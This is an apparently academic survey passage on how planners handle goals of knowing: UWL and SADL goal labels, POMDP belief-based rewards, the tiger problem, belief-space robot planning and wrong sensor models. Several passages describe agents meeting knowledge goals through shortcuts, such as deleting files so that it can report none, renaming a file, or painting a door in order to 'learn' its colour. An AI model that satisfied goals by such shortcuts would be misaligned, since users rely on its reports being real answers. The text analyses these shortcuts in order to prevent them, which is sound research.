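On a computer, such a shortcut can take a single command. A softbot that has to find a file named `paper.tex` could rename some other file `paper.tex`. Golden and colleagues point out that deleting all the files in a directory gives the softbot complete information about its contents. If a planner treated this as a way to list the files, the softbot could delete them and correctly report that there were none.

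Golden's *Leap Before You Look* gives a case where the shortcut arises from a subgoal. The command `ls /papers` lists the files in the directory `/papers`, so it shows the location of `aips.tex` only if that file is there. A planner that treats this condition like any other might plan to move `aips.tex` into `/papers` first, which is pointless if the task is to find the file. If the task is to compress the file, and the softbot plans to compress everything in `/papers`, moving it there first is reasonable. Whether the softbot may make a condition true therefore depends on why it needs the condition to be true.

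### Labels for goals of learning: UWL and SADL

A planner can respect the distinction between finding something out and making it true only if the goal expresses it. *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) introduced UWL, an action language that labels goals of finding out `find-out` and ordinary goals `satisfy`. UWL also labels the effects of actions as `cause` if they change the world and `observe` if they only give the agent information about it.

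Golden and colleagues' planner uses these labels for goals in its description of the `ls` command. The command has four preconditions:

- `satisfy`: the softbot is using the right command interpreter.
- `satisfy`: the softbot is in the directory that it wants to list.
- `satisfy`: the directory is readable.
- `find-out`: the softbot knows the directory's full path.

The softbot may switch to another directory or change the permissions to make the first three true, but it has to learn the path. Because the effects have labels too, a planner can accept a listing for a `find-out` goal and reject a renaming. For the same reason, it can reject painting a door as a way to find out its colour.

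Requiring an observation still leaves open *when* it must take place. Suppose the owner wants to know the door's colour and also wants it white by evening. The robot could paint the door and then look at it, but it would observe the new colour, not the original one the owner asked about. Golden (1999) argues in *Acting on information* that a question about something that can change makes no sense unless it specifies the time to which it refers. It must also specify when the user wants the answer.

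The language SADL, from Golden and Weld (1996), in *Representing Sensing Actions*, makes the time part of the goal. As Golden describes them, its goal labels have these meanings:

- `satisfy(P)`: make P true by any means, and know at the end that it is true.
- `initially(P, tv)`: know at the end whether P was true when the user gave the goal. The variable tv stands for the answer.
- `hands-off(P)`: do not change whether P is true.

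An action that changes P cannot achieve `initially(P, tv)`, because it only obscures the original value. The agent may change P once it has found out that value. The table compares four ways to handle the question about the door, assuming that the camera is accurate and the robot paints the door a new colour.

| Requirement | Look | Paint | Look, then paint | Paint, then look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
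| Know the colour at the end (`satisfy`) | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Observe the colour at some time | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| Know the original colour (`initially`) | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Know the original colour and leave it alone (`initially` with `hands-off`) | Met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Most planners could not express Golden's example goal of finding the file currently named `paper.tex` and renaming it `kr.tex`. If both names were conditions on the final state, one file would have to have two names at once. In SADL, the old name goes under `initially` and the new one under `satisfy`. The two labels can also express a goal of tidiness. For example, the kitchen robot may open the cupboard to look for the cup, provided that it leaves the door as it found it. The robot must therefore check whether the door is open before touching it.

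Sometimes the only way to observe a fact also changes it. If the owner asks whether the light inside the closed fridge is on, the robot can open the door and see that the light is on, but doing so turns the light on. An `initially` goal rightly excludes this as an answer, so the robot may have no plan.

#### Acting first and checking later

An agent does not always need to have its information before it acts. Golden reads Moore's *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* (1985) as requiring an agent to know beforehand that an action will achieve its purpose, and considers this too strict. For example, an agent can find out whether a safe's combination is 31-24-15 by dialling that number. Under Moore's requirement, as Golden reads it, the agent could dial only if it already knew the combination, so it could not use dialling to find out.

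Golden's planner, PUCCINI, therefore lets the softbot assume a condition, act, and verify the condition afterwards. For example, the softbot could compress everything in `/papers` and then list the directory to check that `aips.tex` was there. The planner records that the check is outstanding. The check must be an observation, and the condition must not change between the action and the check. If the softbot moved `aips.tex` into `/papers` after the compression, the file would appear in the listing but still be uncompressed.

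PUCCINI relaxes only what the softbot must know before it acts. The softbot must still know by the time it finishes that it has achieved the goal, and Golden remarks that the planner would not be sound without this requirement.

The labels do not correct a goal that is too weak. In his 1999 paper, Golden considers a user who never again wants email from anyone who has sent her a message with "MAKE MONEY FAST" in its subject line. She asks for a file of these senders' addresses, and the goal requires the file to include the address of everyone who has sent such a message. A file with the address of everyone who has ever written to her meets this condition, but using it to block email would block her friends too. Golden adds a stricter form of the goal, under which an address must be in the file if *and only if* its owner has sent such a message.

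## Success as a probability: POMDPs and robot planning in belief space

A planner that assigns a probability to each possible world can accept small risks, unlike one that must succeed in all of them. In a POMDP, the designer assigns rewards to what happens in the world, and the planner uses the probabilities to calculate the expected reward. In belief-space planning for robots, the designer writes a probability into the goal itself. For example, the kitchen robot must be more than 0.95 sure that the cup is in the cupboard.

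### A reward for believing?

A POMDP planner averages R(s, a), the reward for action a in world state s, over its belief state b:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

Suppose the kitchen robot gets a reward of 1 for stopping with the cup in the cupboard and 0 for stopping with it anywhere else. For the action of stopping, ρ is then the robot's probability that the cup is in the cupboard. This probability is 0.8 after one attempt to put the cup away. If the robot then looks and sees the cup there, the probability rises to 0.97, although the cup has not moved.

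Kaelbling and colleagues concede that the reward function ρ looks strange, because the agent appears to be "rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They reply that the state estimator uses a correct model of actions and sensors, so its probabilities are the true ones and ρ is the reward the agent will actually receive on average. An optimal policy for the belief version of the problem, combined with a correct estimator, is also optimal for the original problem.

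So ρ is a forecast of R(s, a), the reward the agent actually accumulates, which depends on where the cup is. The planner must also forecast its own future beliefs. It can't assume that a look will raise ρ, because a look may also lower the probability, and on average the probability after a look equals the probability before it.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues use a small example to show how such an agent decides when it knows enough. The agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. Once it opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind either door with equal probability.

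If p is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

The table applies this to an agent that begins with no information and hears the tiger on the left twice.

| What the agent has heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door | Value of listening, if this is the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
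| Nothing | 0.50 | −45 | −1 |
| Left once | 0.85 | −6.5 | −1 |
| Left twice | 0.97 | 6.7 | −1 |

After one sound, the agent is probably right about where the tiger is, but it should not open a door yet. If it acts indefinitely and gives later rewards slightly less weight, its best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Two sounds agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and if they disagree, the agent returns to its initial belief. It therefore listens 2 ÷ 0.745 ≈ 2.7 times per door on average, and earns about 6.7 − 2.7 = 4.0 per door.

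The agent's belief determines when it stops listening, but the payoff depends on where the tiger is. If the agent opens a door a hundred times, each time with the same 0.97 belief that the tiger is behind the other one, it earns 10 about 97 times and loses 100 about three times.

If the estimator is wrong, the agent can choose a bad action. Suppose a programmer assumes that listening is always accurate. After one sound the agent is certain, so ρ for opening the other door is 10, and the agent opens it. But the sound is correct only 85 per cent of the time, so the agent loses 6.5 on average instead of gaining the predicted 10.

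The payoffs determine how sure this agent must be before it opens a door, so nobody has to specify a threshold. On the last step, opening a door is better than listening if the agent is more than 0.90 sure where the tiger is. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were 1,000 instead of 100, the agent would have to be about 0.99 sure, and two matching sounds would no longer be enough. Kaelbling and colleagues found that if the accuracy of listening falls from 0.85 to 0.65, the agent must hear the tiger five more times on one side than on the other before opening a door.

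The best action also depends on what the agent can do afterwards. With exactly two steps left, the best policy always begins by listening. If the agent opened a door first, it would face a new pair of doors with no information and one step left, and could then do no better than listen.

Information is valuable here only because it improves a later choice. On the last step, certainty about the tiger's location is worth 10, whether the tiger is on the left or the right, because the agent can open the other door. Believing that both sides are equally likely is worth −1. The planner therefore doesn't need labels like UWL's to separate actions that change the world from actions that observe it. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that almost every action does both, since moving forward may reveal a dead end, and stopping to ask a question takes time.

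### Goals that mention a probability

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez keep the older form of planning, with a goal and a path that leads to it, but make the goal a set of belief states. They write the kitchen robot's goal as

BIn(cup, cupboard, 0.05)

The last number is the error that the owner accepts. She has to choose it herself, because the goal doesn't include how bad a misplaced cup would be for her.

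In the example from which the kitchen robot's error rates come, one object can be in any of three places. The planner describes belief states with statements such as these:

| Statement | When it is true |
|---|---|
| MLLoc(l) | l is the most likely place for the object |
| BLoc(l, ε) | the object is at l with probability at least 1 − ε |
| BVLoc(ε) | there is some place where the object is with probability at least 1 − ε |

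BVLoc resembles a knowledge goal, since it requires the robot to know where the object is but doesn't specify a place. A robot can therefore achieve it by moving the object, the same kind of shortcut as painting the door to learn its colour. Suppose the probabilities of places 0, 1 and 2 are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The robot tries to move the object from place 1 to place 0, and then from place 2 to place 0. Each attempt works with probability 0.8 if the object is where the robot reaches for it, and otherwise changes nothing. The probabilities are now 0.86, 0.04 and 0.10, so the robot has achieved BVLoc(0.15) without looking.

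#### Describing an action by what it does to belief

An ordinary planner describes an action by its effects on the world. Because the robot can't observe the world state, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe its actions by their effects on its beliefs. With the error rates of the example, the operator for moving an object is:

```
Move(start, target)
   effect:        BLoc(target, ε)
   precondition:  ε ≥ 0.2, and BLoc(start, (ε − 0.2) / 0.8)
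   cost:          1
```

The planner works backwards from the goal, calculating the confidence required before each action from the confidence required after it. If a move works with probability 0.8 and the robot must end up 0.7 sure that the object is at the target, the allowed error ε is 0.3 after the move and (0.3 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8 = 0.125 before it. The robot must therefore be 0.875 sure where the object is before it makes the move, since 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7.

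According to this operator, no move can make the robot more than 0.8 sure, which is too pessimistic because the formula ignores the probability that the object was already at the target. A robot that starts out certain that the cup is on the table and tries twice to put it away will be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 sure that it is in the cupboard. The planner can't find this plan for a goal of 0.95, although the state estimator's probability would meet the goal if the robot carried it out.

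The other operator assumes that the robot looks at a place and sees the object there:

```
LookToVerify(target)
   effect:        BLoc(target, ε)
   precondition:  BLoc(target, 0.8ε / (0.8ε + 0.1(1 − ε)))
   cost:          1 − log(probability of seeing the object)
```

For ε = 0.05, the precondition allows an error probability of up to 0.296. The robot must therefore be at least 0.704 sure before it looks, and one sighting then raises its confidence to at least 0.95.

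The effect describes only the favourable outcome, so the cost accounts for the chance that it won't happen. Looking has a cost of 1 as an action, minus the logarithm of the probability of seeing the object, so the total rises as a sighting becomes less likely. At 0.704 the robot sees the object with probability 0.593, so the look costs 1 − log 0.593 ≈ 1.52. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a planner that minimises the total cost prefers plans that are both short and likely to go as it assumes.

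The probability of seeing the object includes false sightings, which account for 0.02 of the 0.66 after one attempt to put the cup away. The planner therefore counts cases in which the camera reports an absent object as favourable. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (Garrett, Paxton and colleagues, 2019) assumes in the same calculation that false sightings never happen, to get a cautious estimate that is easier to compute. In the kitchen example, this estimate would be 0.64. The difference is small here, but it would grow with a camera that often reported absent objects.

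#### A plan that moves nothing

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez run their planner on the goal BLoc(0, 0.05), which means being at least 0.95 sure that the object is in place 0. The initial probabilities for places 0, 1 and 2 are again 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The object is most likely in place 2, but the first plan is to look in place 0 twice.

The planner chooses to look twice at place 0 because, by their formulas, this costs about 3.9, while looking in place 2, moving the object from there and checking place 0 costs about 4.4. (The costs in their own search tree are somewhat higher but rank the two plans in the same order.) Two sightings in place 0 would make the robot 0.96 sure that the object is there, so the plan is sound if it goes as assumed. That happens only about 20% of the time, compared with 29% for the longer plan. A designer can make the planner choose the longer plan by weighting likelihood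 more heavily against effort.

In their run, the robot looks in place 0 and doesn't see the object. Its belief state is now outside the set from which the plan could work, so it makes a new plan to look in place 2, move the object, and then check place 0. The wrong guess in planning led to one unsuccessful look but no false beliefs, because the robot used the assumed sighting only to choose a plan. CANPLAN2 separates planning assumptions from beliefs less fully, since it adds an action's expected effects directly to the agent's belief base.

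#### The estimator as part of the environment

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez describe the controller's environment as including both the kitchen and the robot's own state estimator. The controller outputs actions and receives belief states, and its task is to drive the belief state into the goal set. In their system it can do this only by moving things and looking at them, because no operator changes the estimator.

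They consider it critical that the estimator be as accurate as possible, but allow the planner's model of the estimator to be much rougher. If the planner predicts badly, the robot can detect this from the next belief state and replan. It can't correct the estimator's errors this way, because the estimator's output is its only summary of everything it has done and observed.

The estimator on their real robot, a PR2 with an arm and stereo cameras, allows for errors in an object's position but assumes that the robot never mistakes one object for another, so it could not represent the possibility that the cup in the cupboard is a bowl. It also discards a detection if the position is very unlikely given the current belief state, which protects the robot from stray readings. But if a child has carried the cup to another table, a robot that is nearly certain where it left the cup may discard the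 correct detection and remain nearly certain of the old location.

### How likely the plan is to work, and how sure the robot is at the end

A requirement of "at least 0.95" can apply to two different quantities. Kaelbling and colleagues describe BURIDAN, a planner by Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld (1995), as looking for a plan that reaches a goal state with sufficient probability. This threshold applies to the world state and to the plan as a whole, before the robot acts. BIn's threshold applies to the belief state in which a particular run ends.

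The table compares the two for the kitchen robot, which starts out certain that the cup is on the table. If the cup is already in the cupboard, a second attempt leaves it there. The robot stops at the end of the plan regardless of what it has seen.

| Plan | Probability that the cup ends up in the cupboard | Runs that end with the robot more than 0.95 sure |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cup away once | 0.80 | None |
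| Put it away once, then look | 0.80 | 66% |
| Put it away twice | 0.96 | All |
| Put it away twice, then look | 0.96 | 77% |

BURIDAN has no model of observations. For plans without observations, the two thresholds are equivalent, because the robot's final belief equals the plan's probability of success. When a plan includes a look, the results can differ. Looking never changes the middle column, but it raises the last column from none of the runs to 66 per cent after one attempt, and lowers it from all of them to 77 per cent after two. In the other 23 per cent of the runs in the last row, the camera does not register the cup and the robot ends up only 0.84 sure.

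The probability that the cup is in the cupboard is a weighted sum of the kind that ρ uses, so looking doesn't change it on average. A threshold gives no credit for 0.80, full credit for 0.96, and nothing extra for higher probabilities. A robot below the threshold can therefore gain by looking, while one just above it can only lose. An owner who wanted the robot to make sure would hardly want it to avoid looking because it might find that it had failed.

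If every run ends with the robot more than 0.95 sure, and the estimator is correct, the cup ends up in the cupboard in more than 95 per cent of runs. But a plan can meet the threshold on success and still leave the robot unsure in some runs, as the last row shows. If only some runs reach the belief goal, the goal doesn't determine how many do. An owner who relies on the robot's reports cares most about how sure it is when it reports success, while one who wants a tidy kitchen cares more about how often the cup is put away.

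Some goals do require a condition on belief. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person leave the house with everything she needs. If the designer rewards the robot only for the result, and something else in the house predicts when she needs an umbrella, the robot may learn to fetch one without asking her. A designer who wants the robot to ask first has to make asking part of the task.

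### Planning on an observation that may not come

A planner can't predict with certainty what the robot will see. It could prepare a branch for every possible observation, but in a house with many objects there are soon too many branches to compute. Many planners therefore assume one observation for each look, plan as if it were certain, and replan if the robot sees something else.

Garrett and colleagues note that planning on the most likely observation fails if success depends on any other outcome, as it does when a robot searches for a hidden object. If the owner's keys are equally likely to be in any of ten drawers and the camera makes no errors, the first drawer is empty with probability 0.9, so the planner assumes that the robot will find nothing there. It makes the same assumption about the second drawer, and so on. Christoffersen and colleagues explain that the most likely observation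 is usually that there is nothing to see, so the planner never predicts that the robot will find what it is looking for.

The robot can still find the keys. If its goal is to know where they are, it can plan to succeed by elimination, opening drawers until only one possibility is left. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that such planners find the object if it stays still, the sensor makes no errors, no single exact position has a positive probability, and the planner can always make a new plan. Under the planner's pessimistic assumption, a plan reaches the goal only if it inspects practically every possible position, so every plan has to be long, although the robot will usually come across the object before finishing it.

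Their own planner instead picks the object's most likely position and assumes the robot will observe what it would if the object were there. In the keys example, it would choose one drawer, assume the keys are in it, and plan what to do with them next. The plans are shorter, but the robot has to replan each time a drawer turns out to be empty. If each new plan covers at least a fraction δ of the original probability, and the object and sensor are as before, the robot needs at most about 1/δ plans. In their test domain, δ is one sixth.

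This optimism would be dangerous if the robot acted as though it had already seen the keys. Christoffersen and colleagues' planner models going to look as revealing the target's position, but marks this effect as provisional. A separate step checks the effect against what the robot sees in the simulation, and the plan fails at that step if the target is not there.

A third method lets the planner assume any observation it likes for a price, as in the operator for looking. Garrett and colleagues calculate the price differently from Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez. If an action costs c, works with probability p, and costs c′ to recover from when it fails, they charge

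c + c′/p − c′

which is the expected total if the robot keeps trying until the action works. With both costs equal to 1, an observation with probability 0.5 costs 2, compared with 1.69 under the logarithmic rule. At a probability of 0.1 the costs are 10 and 3.30, so the rule discourages long shots much more strongly. It treats each attempt as a fresh start, which is only an approximation for looking. If the robot fails to see the keys in a drawer, they are less likely to be there the next time.

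#### Using all the outcomes

In *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness*, Curtis, Matheos and colleagues (2024) plan with the estimated probabilities of all an action's listed outcomes instead of choosing a single observation. The engineer lists how each action may change the robot's beliefs, without giving probabilities. For example, after trying to pick up an object, the robot may believe that it is holding the object, that the object is broken, or neither. The planner estimates the probabilities by simulating the actions that seem useful for the goal and counting how often each outcome occurs.

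Curtis and colleagues compared this with planning on the likeliest observation in several simulated tasks, with 20 runs of each. The score is higher if the robot reaches its goal more often and in fewer steps. When the robot had to find and pick up a hidden object, planning with all the outcomes scored 0.63 and planning on the likeliest observation scored 0.27. When it had to stack blocks whose positions it knew only roughly, the scores were almost the same (0.66 and 0.65). They explain that in the stacking task the robot can recover from most failures and each look has only two possible results. A wrong assumption there requires little more than another attempt.

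In Curtis and colleagues' formulation, the goal is a set of beliefs, and the robot earns the reward by reaching one of them. These scores therefore show which planner is better at reaching the required belief. An error in the estimator could make that belief false without lowering the score.

### When the run ends

Curtis and colleagues also end each episode as soon as the robot's belief state is in the goal set. In the kitchen, the robot would stop once it assigned a probability above 0.95 to the cup being in the cupboard, even if another look might have lowered that probability again. If the estimator is correct, this stopping rule doesn't make the threshold less reliable, because whenever the robot stops, the cup is in the cupboard with the probability that the belief state gives, however many times the robot has looked.

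With an incorrect estimator, the run may end because of an error that another look would have corrected. For example, if the estimator treats every image as independent evidence, a smudge on the lens that looks like a cup raises the probability with each image until it exceeds the threshold.

Building an estimator for a real house takes a lot of work because someone has to model what the camera will register for every kind of object and property. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) replaces much of this work with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text. For each statement that matters to the task, such as "the drawer is empty", the system sends the model its camera images and asks whether the statement is true, false, or impossible to determine from the images.

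The belief state has the same three values, so it resembles the knowledge stores of Petrick and Bacchus more than a probability distribution. If nobody has opened the drawer, whether it is empty is unknown, and the planner can include an action to look inside. The planner assumes a convenient answer and replans if the model gives a different one. The robot continues until the goal holds in its belief state.

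They tested the system on symbolic tasks built from real photographs, with ten random seeds for each. It succeeded in 80 per cent of runs on a task where the robot had to clear out a drawer without knowing its contents, and in 70 per cent on one where it had to find sealed boxes, weigh them and throw away the empty ones. Methods that let a language model or vision-language model choose the actions directly succeeded in at most 10 per cent. The test environment kept its own record of where everything was, and a run counted as a success only if it reached the goal state, so these percentages, unlike Curtis and colleagues' score, measure what happened in the simulated world.

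The results support combining a planner with a vision-language model, but the stopping test doesn't protect against a wrong answer from the model. Zhao and colleagues assume during planning that perception is perfectly accurate, so the belief state includes no error rate. Once a statement is marked true or false, it never returns to unknown. The planner can schedule an action to gather information about a statement only while the statement is unknown, so it can't plan a second look to check the first. If the model misses a small block at the back of the drawer and answers that the drawer is empty, a robot whose only task was to empty it will stop. A later image can still change the answer, but only if the robot has another reason to keep working.

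#### A policy without a belief state

Christoffersen and colleagues run the robot without the estimator. They use a belief-space planner in simulation to generate examples of good behaviour, then train a neural network to imitate them from the history of camera images. In their test, a simulated scavenger hunt, the agent has to find a hint in a building, go to the floor marker that the hint describes, and make an irreversible guess. Guessing before the agent can be certain counts as a failure even if the guess is right, so the score depends on both the marker and the agent's information.

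The imitating network succeeded in more than 90 per cent of runs. Agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) succeeded in at most 5 per cent. One of them found the hint almost every time but never learned to use it. Each result comes from a single training run, and the network did worse in buildings larger than those it had trained on, succeeding in 80 per cent of runs with eight rooms and 36 per cent with eighteen. An engineer can observe that the agent waits for the hint before it guesses, but the network contains no number such as 0.95 that she could read or change.

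### Rewards for certainty and rewards for correct prediction

In all these systems, information is a means to something else, such as a tidy cupboard or a safe choice of door. But sometimes the whole task is to gather information, as when a surveillance robot has to keep track of where people are. An ordinary POMDP reward, R(s, a), doesn't fit this task well, because it depends on where the people are and what the robot does, not on how much the robot knows.

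Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, therefore let the designer reward the belief state directly. A natural choice is to reward low entropy, where entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible states:

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

If the robot believes the cup is equally likely to be in the cupboard or on the table, the entropy is 1. If it assigns probability 0.97 to either place, the entropy is about 0.19. The formula doesn't depend on where the cup really is, so the remark about rewarding an agent for its beliefs applies literally here.

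Spaan, Veiga and Lima (2015), in *Decision-theoretic planning under uncertainty with information rewards for active cooperative perception*, keep the reward on the world state and give the agent extra actions. At each step, the agent can predict the value of a hidden variable or decline to predict. It gains reward if it is right and loses reward if it is wrong. The designer can set how confident the agent must be to predict by choosing the size of the loss. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 19, a prediction that the agent believes is right with probability p has an expected reward of p − 19(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.95.

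Suppose the camera has frozen on an old image of the cup in the cupboard, but the cup is now on the table. The estimator treats each copy of the image as new evidence, so the robot soon becomes almost certain that the cup is in the cupboard. It earns nearly the maximum reward at every step under the entropy rule, but under the prediction rule it loses 19 each time it predicts that the cup is in the cupboard.

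The robot's planner won't detect this difference in advance, however, because it calculates expected reward from its own belief state, according to which the prediction is almost certainly right. The prediction rule helps only if the reward comes from a source with better information, such as a simulation's scoring program or a person who checks the kitchen. An agent that learns from the rewards it receives can then discover that its camera is unreliable.

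Both rules treat finding something out the same as making it so. Painting the front door would earn the reward, unless the designer bases the reward on the door's original colour, as with an `initially` goal in SADL.

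## When a believed success is good evidence of a real one

A robot with a frozen camera can become almost certain of something false, but it can't plan to do so. According to its own model of the camera, the confidence it may gain from a favourable image exactly balances the confidence it may lose from an unfavourable one. Four premises together imply that an agent can neither plan to deceive itself nor expect to be wrong more often than its probabilities allow:

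- *Prior:* the agent's initial probabilities match how often each state really occurs in such situations.
- *Sensor model:* the observation function O gives the true probability of each observation in each state.
- *Updating:* nothing but Bayes' rule changes the belief state.
- *Planning:* when the agent compares plans, it averages over every observation it might make, weighting each by its probability.

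For actions that move things, the transition function T has to be right as well.

### Why looking does not raise the average belief

The argument takes one step from the update formula for POMDPs. Multiply both sides by Pr(o | a, b), the probability of the observation, and add up over all observations. The values of O(s′, a, o) sum to 1, because the robot always observes something, even if it is only an empty shelf. This leaves

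Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) b′(s′) = Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The left-hand side is the average belief in s′ after the action. The right-hand side is the probability, before the robot observes anything, that the action leads to s′. A look does not change the state, so the right-hand side is then b(s′), and the expected belief after a look equals the belief before it.

The kitchen robot's figures confirm this. After one attempt to put the cup away, the robot is 0.8 sure that the cup is in the cupboard. Looking raises its confidence to 0.97 with probability 0.66 and lowers it to 0.47 with probability 0.34, so its average confidence after looking is still 0.8. To raise this average, the robot has to choose an action that, according to T, puts the cup in the cupboard.

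The equation follows from the premises about updating and planning alone, so it holds even when the agent's model is wrong. The premises about the prior and the sensor make the agent's averages agree with what really happens. Kaelbling and colleagues need them to defend ρ against the worry "Isn't this delusional?", raised in George Mason University's lecture slides *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

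### Looking until convinced

A patient robot might still hope for a lucky run of images. Suppose it starts with belief p, keeps looking until its belief reaches a threshold t, and then stops. Let q be the probability that it ever gets there. Neither looking nor stopping changes the average belief, which remains p. In the runs that reach the threshold the belief is at least t, and in the others it is at least 0. So p ≥ q × t, and

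q ≤ p/t

From a belief of 0.5, the chance of ever reaching 0.95 by looking alone is at most 0.53. In half of all cases the cup is there and the robot would be right, so false successes have little room. When the robot reaches the threshold, its belief is false with probability at most 1 − t. False successes therefore make up at most (1 − t) × p/t of all runs. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of runs in which the goal is false, gives the chance that the robot convinces itself of a false goal:

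p/(1 − p) × (1 − t)/t

For p = 0.5 and t = 0.95 this is 1/19.

A real sensor can do better than the limit. For example, a detector might register the cup with probability 0.9 if it is there and 0.1 if it is not. Each positive reading then multiplies the odds by 9, and each negative reading divides them by 9. Starting from even odds, the robot's belief passes 0.95 when positive readings outnumber negative ones by two, reaching 0.988 (odds of 81 to 1). This eventually happens if the cup is there, but has only a 1/81 chance of ever happening if it is not.

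Jason's plan pattern for declarative goals has no such limit, because a single sighting ends the goal no matter how many images showed no cup. The chance of a false success therefore approaches 1 as the robot keeps looking.

Statisticians discuss this problem as optional stopping, in which a researcher looks at the data to decide when to stop collecting it. A chapter of the dissertation *Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) distinguishes three meanings of the claim that Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping. One is posterior calibration, meaning that the final probabilities remain accurate whatever the stopping rule. Another is a limit on how often the method misleads a researcher when the hypothesis is false, and the figure of 1/19 is such a limit.

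### A wrong prior

Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the cup is in the cupboard, but in this household the cup is there only one time in ten. The real odds start at 1 to 9, and the two extra positive readings raise them to 9 to 1. When the robot stops, it believes it is right with probability 0.988, but the real probability is 0.90.

The detector still works as the robot assumes, so the robot mistakes an empty cupboard for a full one only once in 81 times. But there are nine empty cupboards for every full one, so more of its believed successes are false. *When several bayesians agree* (1996) considers an onlooker in a similar position, who accepts an investigator's model of the data but starts from a different prior. The paper gives conditions under which the investigator can't design an experiment certain to lower the probability of a chosen hypothesis, and uses an example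 to discuss how the result extends to the onlooker.

Enough evidence normally corrects a bad prior. But an agent with a stopping threshold may stop collecting evidence too early, because it uses that same prior to calculate whether it has enough.

Bayes' rule can't raise a prior of zero, because it only multiplies the prior. In an example from *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025), an agent is certain that it is in the left of two states but is really in the right one, and its only sensor gives the same reading in both. Under the agent's belief, its choice of sensor loses it no reward. Its actual loss is 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible in the example, where γ is the factor by which it discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the loss is 10.

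### A detector that may be stuck

The sensor model can be wrong even if its error rates are right on average, because errors may be correlated. Suppose 5 per cent of detectors are stuck and always give a positive reading. The others have the rates above, 0.9 and 0.1. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 and gets only positive readings.

| Positive readings in a row | Belief if the robot treats them as independent | Correct belief | Probability that the detector is stuck |
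|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.932 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.936 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.99998 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 20 | almost 1 | 0.77 | 0.46 |

Five positive readings have probability 0.95 × 0.9⁵ + 0.05 ≈ 0.611 if the cup is there and 0.95 × 0.1⁵ + 0.05 ≈ 0.050 if it is not. The correct belief that the cup is there is therefore 0.611 / (0.611 + 0.050), or about 92 per cent.

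After three readings, further agreement makes the cup's presence less likely. A working detector misses the cup one time in ten, so a long series without a miss suggests that the detector is not responding to the cup. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analyse the same effect in police line-ups. They take error rates from experiments with witnesses and assume that one line-up in a hundred is biased, meaning that witnesses pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time whether or not he is guilty. With a prior of 0.5, no number of unanimous witnesses can then raise the probability of his guilt to 95 per cent. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

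Setting a stricter threshold won't fix the kitchen robot's fault. If the robot treats readings as independent and requires a belief of 0.9999, then by the looking bound it should report at most one false success in 9,999 empty cupboards. But 5 per cent of the detectors are stuck, and a stuck detector will push the robot's belief past any threshold below 1.

A robot that allows for the fault never reaches 0.95 on positive readings alone, so it keeps looking. A negative reading helps it, because a stuck detector can't produce one. Three positives and one negative give a belief of 0.988. The robot could save time by pointing the camera at a bare wall. A negative reading there would show that the detector isn't stuck, and the five positive readings from the cupboard would then justify a belief of 0.99998.

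This robot in effect treats the condition of its detector as one more thing it is uncertain about. A Bayes-adaptive POMDP does this in general, by treating the unknown parts of T and O as hidden variables. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), which describes software that maintains a POMDP belief state for a large language model, notes that this adds dimensions to the belief state and makes exact updates intractable except in special cases. The designer also has to anticipate the particular fault, because a robot that allows for detectors stuck on positive may still form false beliefs if its detector responds to bowls.

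### What a wrong model costs

The harm from a wrong sensor model depends heavily on the task. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) take a fixed policy and compute how far the real observation probabilities can differ from the model before the policy loses a given share of its value. For each size of difference, they assume the probabilities differ in the way that harms the policy most.

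In the tiger problem, a difference of 0.015 in listening accuracy can reduce the policy's value by a quarter, and a difference of 0.047 can reduce it by 85 per cent. Listening that is 80 per cent accurate instead of 85 is therefore almost enough to make the policy worthless. The agent still opens a door after two matching sounds, but it now finds the tiger about 5.9 per cent of the time instead of 3.0, and each mistake earns it 110 less than opening the right door.

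RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover uses a noisy sensor to judge which rocks are worth sampling, is far more tolerant. The difference must reach 0.71 before a quarter of the value is at risk, and even an arbitrarily bad sensor reduces the value by only about 35 per cent, so most of the reward doesn't depend on the readings.

The direction of an error matters too. In another of Kraske and colleagues' examples, a rover chooses between a long, safe route and a short one where sand may trap it. Sensors that wrongly indicate bad sand on a passable short route make the rover take the long route more often, but it reaches its target just as reliably. If the short route is impassable and the sensors indicate good sand, the rover enters it and never arrives.

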